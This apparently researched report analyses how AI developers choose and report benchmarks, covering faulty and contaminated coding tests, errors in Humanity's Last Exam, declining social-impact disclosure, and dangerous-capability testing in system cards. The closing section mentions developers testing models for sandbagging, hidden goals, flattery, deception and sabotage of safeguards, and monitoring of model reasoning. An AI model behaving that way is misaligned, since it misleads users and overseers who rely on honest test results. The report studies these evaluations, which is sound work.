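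Developers also did not copy how OpenAI ran the test. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, as it had for o3, while Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. GPT-5's 74.9% corresponds to about 357 solved tasks. If OpenAI had included the other 23, the score would have been between 71.4% and 76.0%, depending on how many of those GPT-5 solved.

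Epoch AI found some imitation in the tools that models use. When it runs the benchmark, it gives models a text editor in Anthropic's format and a tool for applying changes in OpenAI's format, partly because other developers often adopt these formats. A shared format is practical for programmers, so developers may adopt them more for compatibility than because of the two companies' prestige.

### OpenAI abandons the test, then its replacement

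On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining tasks were faulty, and models had seen some of the answers during training.

OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three.

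About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, were faulty. That is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark.

The second problem became apparent when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, enough to add about six points to a score. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the task description omitted. The model recalled the setting from later versions of the software.

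OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task, over 15 turns. OpenAI found strong evidence that all three had seen some of the tasks or solutions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced details of the problem and the fix.

OpenAI had warned of this danger when it released the benchmark, because the tasks came from public code, but it kept reporting scores for well over a year. By February 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The remaining differences between models were then so small that faulty tasks and memorised answers mattered a great deal.

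OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, objected the next day. A full audit described on that page found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because the descriptions were ambiguous or the tests required details such as exact names. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers but received no reply.

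OpenAI's own audit reached a similar conclusion. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which the software vendor Hyrax (2026) dates to 8 July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the company's recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks among the 731 in the public set, while human engineers identified 249.

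The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 80.3% passed 587 tasks, but the agent-assisted review left only 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 that OpenAI considered broken. Some of these had lenient tests that accepted incomplete work, but the review put only about 30 tasks in that category. On the others, the model either guessed unstated requirements or had seen the solution before, unless the reviewers were wrong about the task.

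There is only limited evidence that other developers follow OpenAI. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 in September 2026 omits SWE-bench Verified and lists SWE-bench Pro first in its summary table, as OpenAI had recommended in February. But OpenAI had withdrawn that recommendation almost two months before the card was released. The card also omits GPQA Diamond and AIME, which OpenAI had not criticised in its February statement. Anthropic may simply have dropped tests on which its models could no longer improve.

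Independent testers reacted in different ways. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but has kept the results and methods online. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1 of its index, none of them from the SWE-bench family. For coding, the index uses FrontierCode 2.0, whose tasks are private.

### The errors in Humanity's Last Exam

A benchmark can spread widely even if no leading developer made it. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) includes it among 52 benchmarks collected from the official results of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so at least one of the three companies had adopted it by August. It ended the year as the ninth most popular benchmark in Baack and colleagues' ranking.

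Reviewers went through the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* fairly quickly. They did not have to check a question's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark's makers also ran a bug bounty, which rewarded people for finding errors.

In July 2025, FutureHouse disputed about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, after checking them with human reviewers and AI analysis. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Chemistry, biology and medicine account for about 18% of the exam, so if 29% of those questions had bad answers, they would make up about 5% of the exam.

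The makers, Phan and colleagues, responded in a revised version of their paper, reporting that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Using a single reviewer per question would have given 25%, which suggests that the number of reviewers explains part of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's. They also promised HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

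Developers kept using the test even though experts disputed 15.4% of its answers, about one in six, and it was meant to have clear answers. The experts were not necessarily right, so 15.4% is not exactly an error rate.

The exam later got a refined 1,000-question version, HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis lists in its *AI Model Evaluations* and now includes in its index.

The exam has a similar share of faulty tasks to SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned over such tasks. But the two tests differed in how much room models had left to improve, so developers' continued use of the exam may not reflect deference to a norm. The table shows the score a model would get if it failed every faulty or disputed task and passed all the others.

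| Benchmark | Faulty or disputed tasks | Score with only the others correct | A leading score at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, late 2025 | 15.4% | 84.6% | 37.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | At least 16.4% | 83.6% at most | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro, July 2026 | About 30% | About 70% | 80.3% |

In late 2025, a model could still gain 47 points on Humanity's Last Exam before disputed questions limited its score. On SWE-bench Verified, it could gain less than three. Errors in an answer key matter little while models still fail most of the valid questions, but they matter much more once models answer nearly all of those questions correctly. Each developer could have decided to keep Humanity's Last Exam and drop SWE-bench Verified for this reason, without following the leaders.

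By September 2026, Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The disputed questions therefore mattered more, and a cleaner version of the exam was more useful than it would have been a year earlier.

### How to tell copying from a common cause

A new test that is difficult, free and easy to run will appeal to many developers at once. Some will report it before others only because they release a model sooner. The order of adoption can therefore look like imitation even if every company decides independently.

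Suppose a leader reports a new test, and ten rivals each release one model a month, which is close to the 2025 average. Without copying, a rival that hasn't yet reported the test has a 20% chance of including it in its next release. If rivals copy the leader, seeing it report the test raises that chance to 40%. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how similar adoption of the test can look with and without copying.

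| Months since the leader's report | Rivals that have adopted the test without copying | Rivals that have adopted it with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 49% | 78% |
| 6 | 74% | 95% |

On average, half of the rivals would adopt the test within three months even if they all ignored the leader. About 5% of the time, eight or more of the ten would do so, so a single benchmark that spreads quickly is weak evidence of copying. A study of ten such benchmarks could distinguish the two rates fairly well if each company's decisions about different tests were reasonably independent.

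Researchers would also need to know how quickly tests spread when no leader reports them. They could pair each test that a leader reported with one of similar age, subject, difficulty and cost that no leader reported. If the reported tests spread faster, other developers may be copying the leaders, or the leaders may be better at recognising good tests. The comparison would be more convincing if a leader had passed over the unreported test for a reason unrelated to its quality, such as a licensing problem.

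Leaders will also be first to report results on some tests by chance. If 11 developers are equally quick to adopt new tests, one of any given three will be first in 27% of cases. Developers that release more models will be first more often, so the leaders' share of first reports has to be compared with their share of releases.

Baack and colleagues have published their data, which link every benchmark to the models whose announcements mentioned it. Researchers could use the data to work out the order in which companies adopted tests that appeared in 2025. For GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, they would have to add announcements from 2023 and 2024, when companies first used these tests.

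A leader's sudden change is especially informative about whether others follow if the test has not changed. OpenAI's February statement is an imperfect example because it also gave every other developer new evidence about faulty tasks and leaked answers. A company that stopped using the test may have been persuaded by that evidence rather than by OpenAI's example. Imitation would be a much better explanation if a leader quietly dropped a sound test that still distinguished between the best models, and several rivals then did the same.

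A developer's internal list of candidate benchmarks, with the reasons for including each, would show more directly whether staff chose a test because a rival had reported it.

### Turnover and lock-in

Most benchmarks do not keep an early lead, which suggests that developers are not locked in to particular tests. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its index about 30 months after the release of Claude 3. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified 18 months after creating it, and recommended SWE-bench Pro for less than five months.

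Turnover was also rapid in the wider set of 52 benchmarks that Deveci and Ataman studied. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tended to use a benchmark less, or drop it, once their models scored highly on it. On 27 of the benchmarks, at least one of the companies' models had reached 80%. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025.

Deveci and Ataman conclude that models had passed this threshold on nearly all the older tests, though by their own figures it was 24 of the 34 published before 2025. That is still a high proportion, and it helps explain why companies kept looking for new tests.

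These changes are evidence against strong lock-in to individual benchmarks. Developers dropped even the most popular tests when the tests stopped being useful, without needing a law or formal agreement. But a company can replace a benchmark with a similar one. Of the 52 tests, at least nine are translations, subsets, extensions or new editions of others on the list. They include three versions of MMLU, a harder version of MMMU and a second year of AIME.

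The announcements that Baack and colleagues studied show a similar pattern. No benchmark appeared in as many as half of them, but 74.5% included at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning: GPQA Diamond, MMMU, MMLU-Pro, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. All five consist mainly of exam questions, with a strong emphasis on science and mathematics. Developers were therefore much more consistent in the kind of test they used than in the specific test.

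SWE-bench Pro also kept its predecessor's basic design. Its tasks come from programmers' past work, and the descriptions and tests in that work were not written to test models. So the audits found many of the same faults in both benchmarks, including hidden requirements and tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

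Some replacements measure something new. The 2025 tests that Deveci and Ataman collected include BrowseComp, in which a model has to search the web for hard-to-find information, and HealthBench, which tests a model's answers in conversations about health. But none of the three companies had adopted a new test of commonsense reasoning since 2023, although researchers had published several. The companies may have copied one another in neglecting the subject, or each may have decided that it was no longer difficult or commercially useful.

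Replacing benchmarks quickly also gives outsiders less time to find their faults. FutureHouse published its criticism of Humanity's Last Exam six months after the test appeared, while models were still far from the maximum score. The best models had already reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro by the time OpenAI retracted its recommendation of that test.

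## Which properties go unreported, and why

A new benchmark closes a coverage gap only if it measures something that developers weren't already reporting. To find the gaps, researchers have to search model cards and technical reports as well as announcements. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* for seven effects of AI models on society, from stereotyping to energy use. They left out dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon.

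### Seven social impacts in 186 releases

The study covers 186 models that more than 50 developers released between 2018 and September 2025. For each model, the researchers gathered everything the developer published at release. They also found 248 later sources, such as papers and leaderboards, most of them by outsiders. Volunteers with a background in AI research then scored the detail on each impact from 0 to 3:

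- 0: nothing on the subject.
- 1: a vague statement, for example that the developer checks for the problem.
- 2: a concrete result, with little about how the developer obtained it.
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context.

For environmental impact and financial cost, a report also earned 1 point if it gave technical details, such as chip type and training time, that let a reader estimate them.

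| Impact | Release reports with nothing on it | Average detail in the other reports | Third-party results, counted per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1.8 | 1,388 |
| Financial cost of the model | 54% | 1.2 | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 1.6 | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 2.0 | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 2.1 | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 1.6 | 162 |
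| Labour of data workers and moderators | 92% | 1.5 | 0 |

The averages in the third column follow from the study's quarterly scores and its counts of silent reports.

Reuel and colleagues give an overall average of 0.77 for developers' own reports and 2.64 for third parties. The 186 release reports alone average only about 0.56, so the 0.77 probably includes reports that developers published later, which tended to be fuller. (Release reports from academic groups also average 0.77, but that is a coincidence.)

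The comparison also penalizes release reports, but not third-party papers, for omissions. A release report that omits privacy scores 0 for it, while a third-party paper on bias is not marked down for omitting it. Release reports averaged about 1.7 on the impacts they did cover, so slightly more than half of the gap between them and third parties comes from developers not mentioning an impact, and the rest from developers giving less detail.

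Outsiders can fill some of the gaps in developers' reports. They can test a model for bias themselves, and the study found 465 results from such tests. But they can't find out how much a company paid the people who labelled its data or screened violent material. This is the impact that developers report least and that outsiders find hardest to investigate. The study found no third-party results on it.

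The scoring was fairly consistent. Two people independently scored 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them. But the scores measure only how much a source discloses, so a full account of a badly designed test could earn a 3. Some of the study's many co-authors had worked on models or evaluations that it covers.

### Less detail, or different developers?

Reporting has become less detailed on average since 2022, with the sharpest drop in reporting on environmental impact. The yearly averages behind this comparison combine the study's quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models in each quarter.

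| Year | Models | All seven impacts | Bias and stereotypes | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Reporting on bias partly recovered in late 2025. Its average score rose from 0.32 in the second quarter to 1.09 in the third, while the average for environmental reporting fell from 0.27 to 0.18. It is too early to call the rise in bias reporting a change of direction, because the third quarter included only 11 models, and four reports with full marks would be enough to produce an average of 1.09.

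The overall average can also fall when no developer has changed its behaviour. Suppose two developers score 2 with every release, and then four newcomers enter and score 0. The average drops from 2 to 0.67. Something like this has happened. xAI's three models in the study, for example, scored 0 on all seven impacts.

Reuel and colleagues found that Meta described its bias tests in detail when it released OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely in the most recent release they studied. Inexperience can't explain the change, because Meta had already run and reported such tests. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

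These comparisons cover only a few releases per developer, and a small update may come with a shorter report than a major new model. The researchers also scored the latest version of each report, which could make older releases look better than they did when they came out, because developers had had more time to expand those reports.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The same difficulty affects the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a better-known measure of disclosure. It scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they reveal about their models, including training data, computing power, risks and how people use them.

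| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the index's researchers relied on what companies had already published, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which prompted the companies to disclose more. The researchers rewrote the indicators for the 2025 edition, the most recent. Several became harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

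They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. The published figures imply that these four averaged about 22 and the other nine about 49, so adding the four accounts for roughly half of the fall from 58.

Individual companies' scores fell too. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. New companies cannot have caused these declines, but the stricter indicators could have, at least in part. It is better evidence of declining disclosure when a company stops publishing something it used to publish. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in building its model in 2024 but no longer did by 2025, even though it had one of the highest scores in the index.

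*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This gap affects almost every other published result, because readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization, and outsiders rarely have access to the training data to check.

### Explanations from ten interviews

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025 to find out why developers leave some properties unreported. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two for universities and one for a civil society organisation. The researchers found the interviewees through their own professional contacts, showed them the trends and asked for possible causes. The answers are both informed guesses about the industry and accounts of decisions the interviewees had witnessed. They are still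 useful because each explanation predicts a different pattern in the scores.

One common explanation was that no good test exists. An evaluator at a company complained that most social impacts had no meaningful evaluation and that designing one took a lot of time. An academic made a similar point about bias, which depends heavily on context. Stanford HAI gives the example of a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool but not one that diagnoses patients.

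This may explain why a developer doesn't publish a single, definitive score for bias, but it doesn't explain why a developer would publish no results at all. Developers can use BBQ, a stereotype test that some of them already report, and outsiders have produced hundreds of results on bias. Reuel and colleagues also attribute the near-absence of reporting on labour to a lack of reliable methods. But their appendix lists three established sets of standards for the treatment of data workers, and a company can publish what it pays those workers without a benchmark.

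Fear of bad publicity better explains the missing environmental figures. One interviewee thought companies had stopped publishing them because the subject had become sensitive and the numbers might make them look bad. Developers reported their environmental impact in some detail in 2022, even though measuring it was sometimes difficult then too, since a company that rents computing power may not know where the data centre is or how it gets its electricity.

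Fear of reputational damage can also encourage reporting. Half of the release reports covered sensitive content, more than any other impact. Two interviewees linked this to the harm an offensive answer can do to a company's reputation. Anyone can post a screenshot of a chatbot praising violence, so the developer gains little by not mentioning the risk. But users are much less likely to notice that a model works slightly worse for speakers of one dialect.

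An interviewee who worked on model design cited politics as another reason, saying the company played down bias "given the current political climate". That may be true of this company, but it doesn't fit the industry's figures well. The average for bias had already dropped from 0.87 to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024. By the time of the interviews a year later, it was at its highest since early 2023.

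Cost is an obstacle for small organisations, and a non-profit employee mentioned a shortage of researchers to do the work. Cost is a much less convincing explanation for the largest companies, which can easily afford to run a public set of questions about stereotypes. BigScience, an academic collaboration, averaged 0.86 across the seven impacts, higher than OpenAI's 0.74 or Anthropic's 0.51.

The interviewee who had mentioned politics also said that companies often run these evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business results or are legally required. The transparency index offers some support for this. Its three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78, and all sell mainly to other businesses, which are more likely than ordinary users to ask for documentation before they buy. However, Amazon has a similar business and was only in the middle group.

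None of the interviewees quoted in the study said that a company had left something out because the leading developers did. This is only weak evidence that imitation doesn't matter, because the interviewers never asked about rivals. Their list of possible barriers included time, legal risk, reputation and resources.

### Gaps that would remain without a leader

Reporting gaps that non-profits and universities share with companies are unlikely to come from copying the leading developers. The table shows the average level of detail for five of the seven impacts.

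| Developer | Bias | Unequal performance | Environment | Privacy | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Alibaba | 0.00 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| xAI | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
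| All companies | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Non-profits | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Academic groups | 0.38 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Scores for labour and privacy are low almost everywhere, including among non-profits and academic groups. These gaps would probably exist even if the leading companies had no influence, though a leading company could help close them by publishing its own figures.

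The gap in environmental reporting looks more commercial. Academic groups and non-profits gave more than twice as much detail as companies, though they developed only 20 of the models in the study. After adjusting for the developer's country and the year, their odds of giving a more detailed environmental report were about four times those of companies.

Companies may all withhold figures because the first to publish would attract the criticism. If so, a prominent developer could encourage others to publish by going first. Meta published detailed figures, averaging 2.75 out of 3, but Anthropic averaged 0 and OpenAI 0.29. Meta's example wasn't enough on this subject, though rivals might have paid more attention to a company with a stronger model.

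The idea that leaders set the norm is even harder to reconcile with the scores for bias. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic reported on bias in more detail than Mistral, Alibaba or xAI. If those three had copied the leaders' reports, they would have covered bias too. They may have copied the leaders' announcements instead, which would fit Baack and colleagues' finding that no developer's announcements in 2025 included bias tests. Imitation could therefore help explain why announcements omit these tests, but it can't explain why some companies also omit them from their longer documents.

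### What "general knowledge" covers

A widely reported test can have gaps of its own. Baack and colleagues examined the subjects in five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning:

| Test | Science and mathematics | Some of the other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 100% | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | At least 57% | Humanities and social science 9%, engineering 4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 37% | Law 9%, philosophy 4%, history 3% |
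| MMLU | 33%, including technology and engineering | Humanities 23%, social sciences 21% |
| MMMU | 23% | Engineering 26%, art and design 11% |

When the questions from the five tests are pooled, 30.4% are on science, including mathematics, and 3.1% are on art and design. But pooling gives the most weight to the tests with the most questions, and GPQA Diamond has only 198. Results tables usually give each test one line regardless of length, and if each test counts equally, science and mathematics make up about half of the total. Developers also often report separate mathematics contests, such as AIME.

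The imbalance partly reflects how people write these tests. Humanity's Last Exam calls for precise questions with clear answers that a model can't look up, and it emphasises mathematics as a test of deep reasoning. Such questions are much easier to write about algebra than about the merits of a novel. A company that wanted a broad, automatically marked exam would face the same problem even if it ignored its rivals.

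The tests' stated aims are much broader than their contents. MMMU and MMLU-Pro aim to track progress towards AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. Four of the five tests emphasise reasoning over knowledge, but none clearly defines the difference. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer difficult exam questions, mostly in technical subjects, but much weaker evidence of its general knowledge or judgement.

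### Languages other than English

Only one of the 15 most popular benchmarks in 2025 announcements, MMMLU, tests a model in several languages. It is a translated exam, so it can show whether a model answers the same questions as well in another language, but not whether the model knows the laws or customs of the places where people speak that language. Of all 231 benchmarks, about 8 tested performance across languages and 5 tested translation, compared with about 51 for mathematics.

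Models can do much worse in a local dialect than in a country's standard language, as a Slovenian test of common sense shows. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%.

| Model | Standard Slovenian | Cerkno dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 88.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.0% | 53.6% |

Mistral's and Meta's models did well in standard Slovenian but barely better than chance in a Slovenian dialect. A company that tested only the standard language would have missed the gap.

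Stanford HAI also points to HELM Arabic, on which a model from Arabic.ai scored 0.86, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.82 and GPT-5.1 at 0.81. This is weaker evidence that global developers neglect Arabic, because Arabic.ai helped develop the test. Leading developers don't always have poor results to hide, since GPT-5.2 came first on the Indic LLM Arena, where people compare models in more than 20 Indian languages.

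Developers have plenty of regional tests to choose from. Stanford HAI lists 26 regional benchmarks and evaluation platforms, including one that covers 64 African languages. But no developer could fit results from all of them into an announcement, and a test of Estonian means little to most readers. Developers also have no obvious way to agree on which languages to include. A single translated exam is a convenient compromise, and companies might well have settled on one even if no leading developer had done so first.

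### Do the properties change when the tests do?

The tests developers used in 2025 suggest that they change which properties they report, as well as replacing old tests with harder versions of the same thing. This table sorts some of those tests by publication year. A test can count towards more than one row.

| What the test measures | Published in 2023 | Published in 2024 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
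| Mathematics | 11 | 14 | 8 |
| General reasoning and knowledge | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Coding | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Work as an agent | 0 | 6 | 21 |
| Languages and translation | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Health advice | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Social bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Developers kept adopting new tests of mathematics and coding, but they also took up tests of agents and health advice, two things companies were starting to sell. The table can't show what developers had stopped measuring, because it includes only tests still in use in 2025.

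In 2022, release reports covered environmental cost in more detail than any other social impact, with an average score of 1.71. By 2025, that average had fallen to 0.23, level with privacy and above only labour. Developers stopped reporting many capability tests because of saturation, but that can't explain this decline, because a model's energy use has no maximum score to reach. Developers could have kept publishing the same measurements with every release.

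## Safety tests in system cards

Release announcements report few safety tests, so anyone looking for a norm in safety testing has to read the system cards. By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tested their models for the same three dangerous capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. They also tested whether a model misbehaves without being asked to. But they mostly used different tests and often left out details needed to interpret the results.

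### Where the subjects came from

These subjects come largely from the developers' safety frameworks, policies that set out which capabilities a company considers most dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Both set capability thresholds. In biology, for example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 against two thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. The lower was the ability to help people with little expertise through the main steps of creating a biological threat, and the higher was the ability to greatly speed up advanced or state-scale work.

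A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, so the company has to test whether each new model has crossed one. It then publishes the results to justify the model's rating. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists tests for the "High" threshold, then tests for the stricter "Critical" threshold, then tests that are only informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusions that GPT-6.2 Astra reached Critical for cyberattack and High for both biology and "AI self-improvement", OpenAI's term for automating AI research.

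The ratings affect how a company can use and sell a model. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical for cyberattack, and OpenAI planned to let only a group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities at first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes stricter controls on the company's own use of the model. A developer with a framework therefore has a practical reason to run these tests, whatever its rivals publish. Frameworks can also lead to new benchmarks, as OpenAI's did with SWE-bench Verified.

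Frameworks don't explain every choice of test. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5's hacking abilities even though its policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. xAI tested Grok 4 on biology and hacking without rating it under any framework. xAI may have been following the leaders, but public commitments are another possible cause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all made voluntary commitments to test for chemical and biological risks. Companies that make the same commitment will test the same subject even if they don't read each other's system cards.

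Developers added tests of a model's own misbehaviour in different ways. Google DeepMind included thresholds for them in its framework. OpenAI treated sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, as a research topic and gave it less weight than its main subjects. Anthropic published by far the most, including tests for hidden goals, flattery of users and attempts to sabotage safeguards.

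These tests have since become more important at OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step, so it could do serious damage if it misbehaved or if a criminal used it. OpenAI now requires such models to undergo alignment tests before its staff can use them. Pages 20 to 70 of the Astra card's PDF cover alignment and how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. The framework's own tests start on page 71.

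### Which developers cover them

The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about dangerous capabilities by late 2025. The table counts the pages the institute cited for each subject, a rough measure of how much each company disclosed.

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Model's own misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
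| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 65 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 1 | 2 | None | 2 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Mentioned briefly | Mentioned briefly | None | None |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None | None | None | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | None | None | None | None |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None | None | None | None |

Google DeepMind also published seven pages on cyberattack and AI research in a separate technical report.

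All five Western developers reported on biology and cyberattacks, and outsiders such as the Institute record any company that does not. Testing for these two dangers was therefore close to a de facto norm among Western developers. Only the three companies with the longest cards covered automated AI research. The Chinese developers reported on none of the four dangers, although they may have run tests they did not publish.

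A company can meet this norm with very little. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people plan or carry out attacks with such weapons, but gave no method or results. The label "biology and chemistry" can also overstate what a company tested. Anthropic neither tested Sonnet 4.5 for chemical risk nor had outsiders do so, while OpenAI and xAI concentrated on biology. Google DeepMind had the broadest coverage, with experts also examining its model's answers on radiological and nuclear subjects.

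### Different tests of the same danger

The four developers that named their tests overlapped most in biology. This table lists the main tests the Institute found.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), part of LAB-Bench, long virology tasks | VCT, an adapted part of LAB-Bench, TroubleshootingBench, unpublished questions | VCT with one correct answer, part of LAB-Bench, WMDP | VCT without images, BioLP-Bench, WMDP |
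| Cyberattack | Cybench, CyberGym, 23 private challenges, simulated networks | Hacking challenges, five simulated networks | InterCode-CTF, Hack the Box, an in-house set, eight skills challenges | Cybench, WMDP |
| Automated AI research | Hard part of SWE-bench Verified, two in-house sets, a survey on staff use | SWE-bench Verified, MLE-Bench, PaperBench, in-house tasks | Five tasks from RE-Bench | None |
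| Model's own misbehaviour | Automated audits, study of the model's internal workings | Tests of deception with broken tools and missing images | Tests of stealth and situational awareness | MASK, MakeMeSay |

All four companies used some form of the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests how well a model solves problems in laboratory work with viruses. Three used material from LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research. Anthropic and xAI both used Cybench, the only named cyberattack test that any of the companies shared. Anthropic and OpenAI both used SWE-bench Verified to assess models' ability to do AI research, but Anthropic ran only the harder tasks. No two companies used the same named test of misbehaviour.

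Biology may have more shared tests because outside specialists wrote them early. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the virology test, and FutureHouse made LAB-Bench. A company would need virologists to write its own test of a model's knowledge of viruses, so using an existing one is much cheaper. Developers can write tests of lying or sabotage themselves, and each has its own ideas about how a model should behave.

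Some of xAI's choices fit the theory that smaller developers follow the leaders. xAI used MakeMeSay, a test from OpenAI, and it switched from Cybench to CyberGym for Grok 4.5 after Anthropic had reported on CyberGym. But using a rival's test didn't necessarily give xAI a rival's score to compare with its own. Stanford HAI found no MakeMeSay result for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out a month after Grok 4.1.

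Even the virology scores are hard for a buyer to compare from the test's name alone, because xAI left out the questions with images and Google DeepMind used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer.

### What three reports left out

STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, sets out what that information should be. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in 2025 with advice from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its criteria cover:

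- the threat: what danger the test relates to, which results would confirm or rule out a concern, and an example question
- the test: how many questions it has, what type they are and how the testers graded the answers
- elicitation: which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active and how they got the best performance out of it
- performance: average scores, uncertainty and the number of runs
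- the baseline: how human experts did, or another suitable comparison
- interpretation: what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind and how long it had to study the results before release

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard existed. For most tests, two of the researchers judged each criterion separately before all three agreed on a verdict. They also invited the companies to comment. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so typical reports were probably worse.

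| Report | Criteria met at least in part | Details it gave | Details it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
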